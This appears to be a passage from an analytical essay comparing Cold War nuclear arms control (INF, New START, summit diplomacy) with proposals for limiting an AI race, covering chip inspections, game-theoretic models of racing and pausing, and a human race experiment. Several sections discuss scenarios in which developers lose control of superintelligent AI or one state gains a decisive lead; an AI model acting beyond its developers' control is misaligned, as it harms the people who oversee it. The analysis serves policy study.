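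As Baker notes, the two governments accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles in the INF Treaty before accepting them in START for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. This order fits Schelling's advice to negotiate minor items for practice. It does not prove that the practice led to START, since the same political changes in Moscow could have produced both treaties.

### The summits of 1985 to 1988

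Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985, where they declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and each accepted an invitation to visit the other's country. They met again in Reykjavik in October 1986 but reached no agreement because they could not settle the limits on Reagan's missile-defence programme. They signed the INF Treaty at their Washington summit in December 1987 and exchanged the ratification documents at their Moscow summit in May and June 1988.

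Regular meetings may have lengthened the shadow of the future. A leader who broke a promise would soon have to face the other again, and the negotiations survived the failure at Reykjavik. Axelrod also recommends more frequent dealings to raise *w*. But each round of an arms race is a decision about weapons, and a summit does not by itself help either side detect a violation or respond to it sooner. The two states also already expected to deal with each other indefinitely, and Reagan was in his final term, when Oye would expect a leader to discount the future more heavily.

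Earlier summits are further evidence against this explanation. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev met every year from 1972 to 1974, and Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II at another in 1979. That treaty still relied on national technical means for verification, so regular meetings were evidently not enough to get inspectors into Soviet bases.

The rival explanation is that Soviet preferences changed after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Coe and Vaynman draw on memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings, which indicate that the political leadership reconsidered the military's objections to inspection. The leaders concluded that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that inspections might embarrass them but would hardly affect the balance of power. Moscow now valued joint restraint under inspection (R) more, which could make a treaty acceptable without any change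 in *w*. The change in Soviet preferences cannot be the whole explanation, because the Americans had also reduced the access they demanded. The two sides were still arguing about verification after they had agreed which missiles to ban.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* proposes that uncertainty about whether the rival would cheat helped produce the treaty. A government that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to sign an agreement. Political upheaval in the rival country can make that government less sure, making a deal worth the risk if monitoring is strict enough. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still debating whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had meanwhile been studying Reagan's troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses of 1986, although there are few precise accounts of what they concluded.

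The earlier comparison between tit-for-tat and constant building shows how this could work. With *w* at 0.9 and a disastrous S of −20, a state needed a 57 percent chance that its rival would reciprocate. If inspections expose cheating early enough to raise S to −10, the required chance falls to 41 percent. A government whose confidence has risen from 10 to 50 percent would accept a treaty with inspections but refuse one without them.

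Gorbachev's rise, the summits and the new inspection proposals came so close together that historians cannot fully separate their effects. But the Soviet reassessment and the narrower American demands both bear directly on the issue that had blocked the first round of talks. The summits probably mattered more because they helped each side learn what the other wanted and settle terms than because they made either government care more about the future.

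### Treaties that ended while dealings continued

In December 2001, George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He wanted defences against smaller hostile states and did not base the decision on Russian cheating. In 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, he and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which, as Baker notes, had no verification system of its own. American intelligence agencies expected Russia to comply anyway because a larger arsenal was expensive to maintain, so the agreement depended little on the threat of retaliation.

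The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 in retaliation for the Russian missile, five years after it publicly accused Russia of a violation. The delay lends some support to the complaint that Washington responds slowly.

New START lasted longer. The United States and Russia suspended inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and extended the treaty for five years in 2021. In February 2023, Russia suspended the treaty's inspections and data exchanges. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin would resume them only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and France and Britain joined arms control talks. Oye had suggested that linking issues could strengthen cooperation, since a state that cheats on one may lose benefits on another. In this case, linking arms control to the war in Ukraine damaged the treaty.

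The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. This reciprocity left each side knowing less about the other. In January 2025, the State Department said that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but it had high confidence that there had been no large-scale violation. The loss of inspections had reduced the chance of detecting a small violation much more than the chance of detecting a large one.

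New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that in September 2025 Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said the idea sounded good but apparently made no formal reply before the deadline. PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* reports that, after the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would observe the limits as long as it saw the United States doing so.

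It was unclear whether Washington had agreed to anything. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discuss reports of a six-month handshake deal, but RFE/RL reported that Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, told an audience on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement. Lewis and Stein point out that even a real deal would have lacked agreed definitions. For instance, the United States could, without Russia knowing, put more warheads on its submarines when they returned to port.

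The two governments also disagreed about what should follow New START. Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* describes American demands for an agreement that would cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's build-up. Fearon thinks a long time horizon can prolong this kind of dispute over terms.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no talks on limits. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. The leaders also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace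 declaration*, traces this wording to Reagan and Gorbachev's statement of 1985. A treaty with inspections followed that statement within about two years, but only after both sides had changed their positions on access.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the summit that working-level coordination between the three governments would continue. The expiry of New START thus did not end the states' dealings with each other, but it removed binding limits, shared definitions and the legal basis for inspections. If this reduced the yearly chance of catching a violation from 0.25 to 0.1, the *w* needed for restraint would rise from 0.80 to 0.91. Two governments with a *w* of 0.85 could then return to an arms race even if neither cared any less about the future.

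## What the nuclear record can and cannot show about limiting AI

The nuclear treaties have become a model for people who want international limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Washington and Moscow distrusted each other deeply, yet they capped their missiles, let each other count them and kept talking when negotiations failed. By analogy, rival AI companies or states, above all the United States and China, could restrain themselves if each could detect the other's violations, limits came in steps and talks continued. The most ambitious proposals concern artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because its developers might lose control of it.

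### Counting chips instead of missiles

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Baker proposed in 2023 that inspectors focus on these chips, since algorithms and data are harder to track. Each chip would contain a mechanism such as a tamper-evident log of its activity, and inspectors would check that nobody had removed or altered the mechanism. A treaty might then require a developer to stop training a model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached an agreed level.

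Baker looked for a nuclear precedent for each likely objection. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, which is a precedent for disclosing the locations of data centres even though these may be sensitive. New START inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design, which suggests that inspections could also protect companies' trade secrets. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for inspections of civilian nuclear material, or less.

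Baker also advises governments to build a limited system first and extend it later. The IAEA's earliest safeguards covered only research reactors, and governments widened them in stages. Changes that the agency could adopt by majority vote came years sooner than those that national legislatures had to ratify. A first AI agreement could therefore be narrow, as long as its inspectors' powers were easy to expand.

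All of this depends on chip mechanisms that are secure and affordable and that protect secrets. In 2023, developing them still required considerable research. Even with such mechanisms, chips may be a poor measure of AI capability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

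Suppose a treaty caps each side at 100,000 chips, and each year better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability. After five years, about 3,000 chips can do what 100,000 did at first, and a site with 3,000 chips is much easier to hide. By contrast, a missile silo still counted as one silo five years after SALT I. Baker recognised that treaty thresholds would have to change as algorithms improved, but lower thresholds would mean inspecting more sites, at greater cost.

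Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about a ban confined to superintelligence. They draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's finding that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is not integrated into the rest of the economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, especially if states kept its training centres apart from the computers that run military AI. That is less plausible if companies train their commercial products and their most advanced systems on the same chips.

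### Whether an AI race would have a next round

The shadow of the future can discourage cheating only if the victim could still respond afterward. According to the usual argument for racing to superintelligence, the victim could not. As Katzke and Futerman reconstruct that argument, the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. This would require capabilities to improve very suddenly and the new system to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents.

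A small change to the earlier calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose cheating brings a chance *h* of a lasting lead, in which case the cheat earns T every year from then on. Otherwise an ordinary arms race follows. Under permanent retaliation, restraint is at least as good when

w(1−h) ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the usual payoffs, the required *w* rises from 0.5 when *h* is 0 to 0.67 when *h* is 0.25. When *h* is 0.5, the required *w* reaches 1, so no government is patient enough.

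But a decisive lead is far from certain. If capabilities improve gradually, other states can keep up, and AI development looks more like a series of military budgets than a surprise attack. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Other analysts they cite expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

AI also fits poorly with the requirement that payoffs stay stable. AI systems already do much of the engineering that goes into new AI systems, so progress may speed up during the race. Faster progress can change what each side gains from cheating, as in Majeski's model of innovation. It also makes the same delay in detecting a violation more harmful, because a violation that goes unnoticed for a year does more damage if that year brings as much progress as the previous five.

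The number of players is more favourable for now. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model only two states because so few have the necessary computing power and talent. They expect more players to make a pause harder to sustain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries. Most presumably could not afford the largest training runs, but cheaper methods would let more of them compete.

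Governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. The legal problem this poses can be overcome. The IAEA inspects commercial nuclear plants, and the nuclear-armed states volunteered some of their own for inspection so that other countries would not feel at a commercial disadvantage. Political will is harder to find. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI.

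The nuclear analogy is most convincing if AI advances gradually, depends on scarce chips and remains in the hands of a few developers, and least convincing if one hidden project could win permanently. We can't tell from nuclear history which of these situations we are in, because no nuclear power after 1949 gained the kind of lead that advocates of an AI race expect.

### Which game the rivals are playing

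Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring decisive power, and conclude that racing would be self-defeating. A rival that feared permanent defeat might attack the project before it was finished. The winner might lose control of a system stronger than its own army. Even a system it controlled could give a few people enough power to overthrow democracy at home. Both states should therefore prefer joint restraint to winning, which makes the contest a Stag Hunt.

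In their illustrative payoffs, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and restraint alone 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. Another of their examples requires far more trust. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident of Chinese restraint. Trust could solve the problem in a Stag Hunt, but how much is needed depends on the payoffs and risks.

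Roussel and colleagues make the game depend on how bad the loss of control would be. Each state either pauses, with no risk of catastrophe, or races, which gives it a better chance of winning but a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The cost of catastrophe, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, which equals 1. The other variables are *s*, the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85); W, the winner's advantage; σ, the uncertainty about the technology; and *p*, a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. With B = (1−s)/σ, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival when

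C ≥ W(1−e^(−B))p/(1−s) − 1,

and will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ sW(e^B−1)p/(1−s) − 1.

If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between the two values, they are in a Stag Hunt, and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If instead one state would win 88 percent of the time and C is 2, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. The laggard would join the pause only if C were at least 3.6.

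The results are sensitive to the assumed risk. If racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15 percent, the lower threshold for evenly matched states rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. But most of this evidence comes from the United States and Europe, and it shows little about how leaders in Washington or Beijing would weigh that fear against defeat.

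Below the lower threshold, evenly matched states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a long horizon might help. If the contest repeated, the model's payoffs at a C of 1 imply that permanent retaliation could sustain a pause with a *w* of only about 0.24. But the contest does not repeat in the model, because the game ends when one state wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a version in which states choose repeatedly.

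Perhaps only one side thinks it is in a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that Washington has loosened some restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd for a government committed to winning. Public conduct is weak evidence of secret plans, as the American documents from 1955 showed. But if China isn't racing, an American effort to win could lead it to start.

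### Restraint from fear of a shared disaster

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several competing companies supported the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention.

In the model, two firms continuously choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster may strike at any moment, and the risk grows with the gap between the leader's capability and safety. The gap between the two firms' capabilities does not affect the risk. A disaster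 permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant disaster rate at which endless racing would be worth as much as it is under the actual risks. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 1/2, which gives the following ranges.

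| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1−g)(α−β)** | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| **Between the two cutoffs** | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| **Above (1−g)α** | Above 1 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

Pacing here means keeping capability level with safety. If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1−g)(α−β). A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1−g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows down. Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither gains by slowing down alone.

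Even when risk is high, the leading firm prefers to keep racing if capabilities are already far above the safety level, because waiting for safety to catch up is too slow and dangerous. A slowdown may therefore be easier to arrange early, before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

Each firm's strategy depends only on current capabilities and the current level of safety, so the three ranges in the table do not depend on punishment for past cheating. Pacing is attractive to a firm because a disaster would destroy its own profits too. Patience still helps when risk rises during a race, because a patient firm cares more about the greater dangers ahead. But this mechanism differs from Axelrod's, in which a state holds back because its rival would retaliate.

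Fudenberg and Koh separately analyse retaliation, in which both firms pace unless one departs from the plan, and then both race forever. When the risk is low enough to make this threat credible, it can sustain pacing if and only if both firms prefer permanent pacing to joint racing at every capability level they reach. With the profits described above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so the threat does not make permanent pacing possible at any lower level of risk. The detection-lag formula helps explain why. In this version each firm sees the other's progress immediately, so the lag is zero and restraint holds whenever R is at least as large as P.

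Hidden progress makes retaliation slower. In another version, a firm's new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys them, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of L(1−g) before its rival reacts. Within the middle range, if the risk never rises above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag. With the example's values, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the safety level, that maximum is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at 0.9. The higher hazard thus lets firms sustain pacing with a lag almost seven times as long. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at any lag.

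Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten this lag. Like the monitors at Soviet and American missile factories, they would watch what was being built before it was deployed. Chip inspectors might see that a company was training something, while these evaluators could also see how capable it was.

Nobody knows the effective hazard of real AI development, so we cannot tell which row of the table applies. The model also assumes that both firms agree on the risk, that safety advances at the same speed whatever they do, and that neither can win outright. The two firms could represent the United States and China, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but states that fear conquest more than lost profits may accept greater risks.

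### An AI race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an expected total of nine.

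The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum setback risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
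| **10%** | 97 | 64% |
| **60%** | 105 | 56% |
| **90%** | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but people did not. A separate measure of willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added the 10 percent group, whose members chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

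The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title implies. Players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was the opposite. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the results don't establish what caused the choices.

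The game's rules may explain much of the Unsafe play. Ignoring the prize and the setback, a single round is a Deadlock, since each player gets 2 points if both play Unsafe and only 1 if both play Safe. Over nine rounds, two players who always play Safe can expect 59 points each. But against an opponent who always plays Safe, one Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that choice adds only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected total to about 99 points.

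Players could see each other's past choices perfectly, yet more than half of their choices were Unsafe. Visibility alone evidently does not produce restraint when a narrow lead wins a large prize. However, the experiment does not test Fudenberg and Koh's main mechanism, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The players were also anonymous strangers playing for a few pounds, so they had little future relationship to protect.

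### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. It warned of catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI but set no limits on development. A year later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not limit how capable AI may become or create any inspections. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a rule under pressure, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch.

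In October 2026, restrictions on superintelligence were still proposals in the work of Rendall and colleagues. They recommended bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as one of the first steps. The dialogue promised at the Shenzhen summit the following month concerned nuclear risks. The two countries had thus exchanged general assurances without building even the limited inspection system that Baker had recommended as a starting point.

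Some cooperation could begin without inspections. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose that rival countries likewise share methods for keeping AI under control. Neither country would have to verify that the other had used them, since each would benefit if its rival kept control of its own AI.
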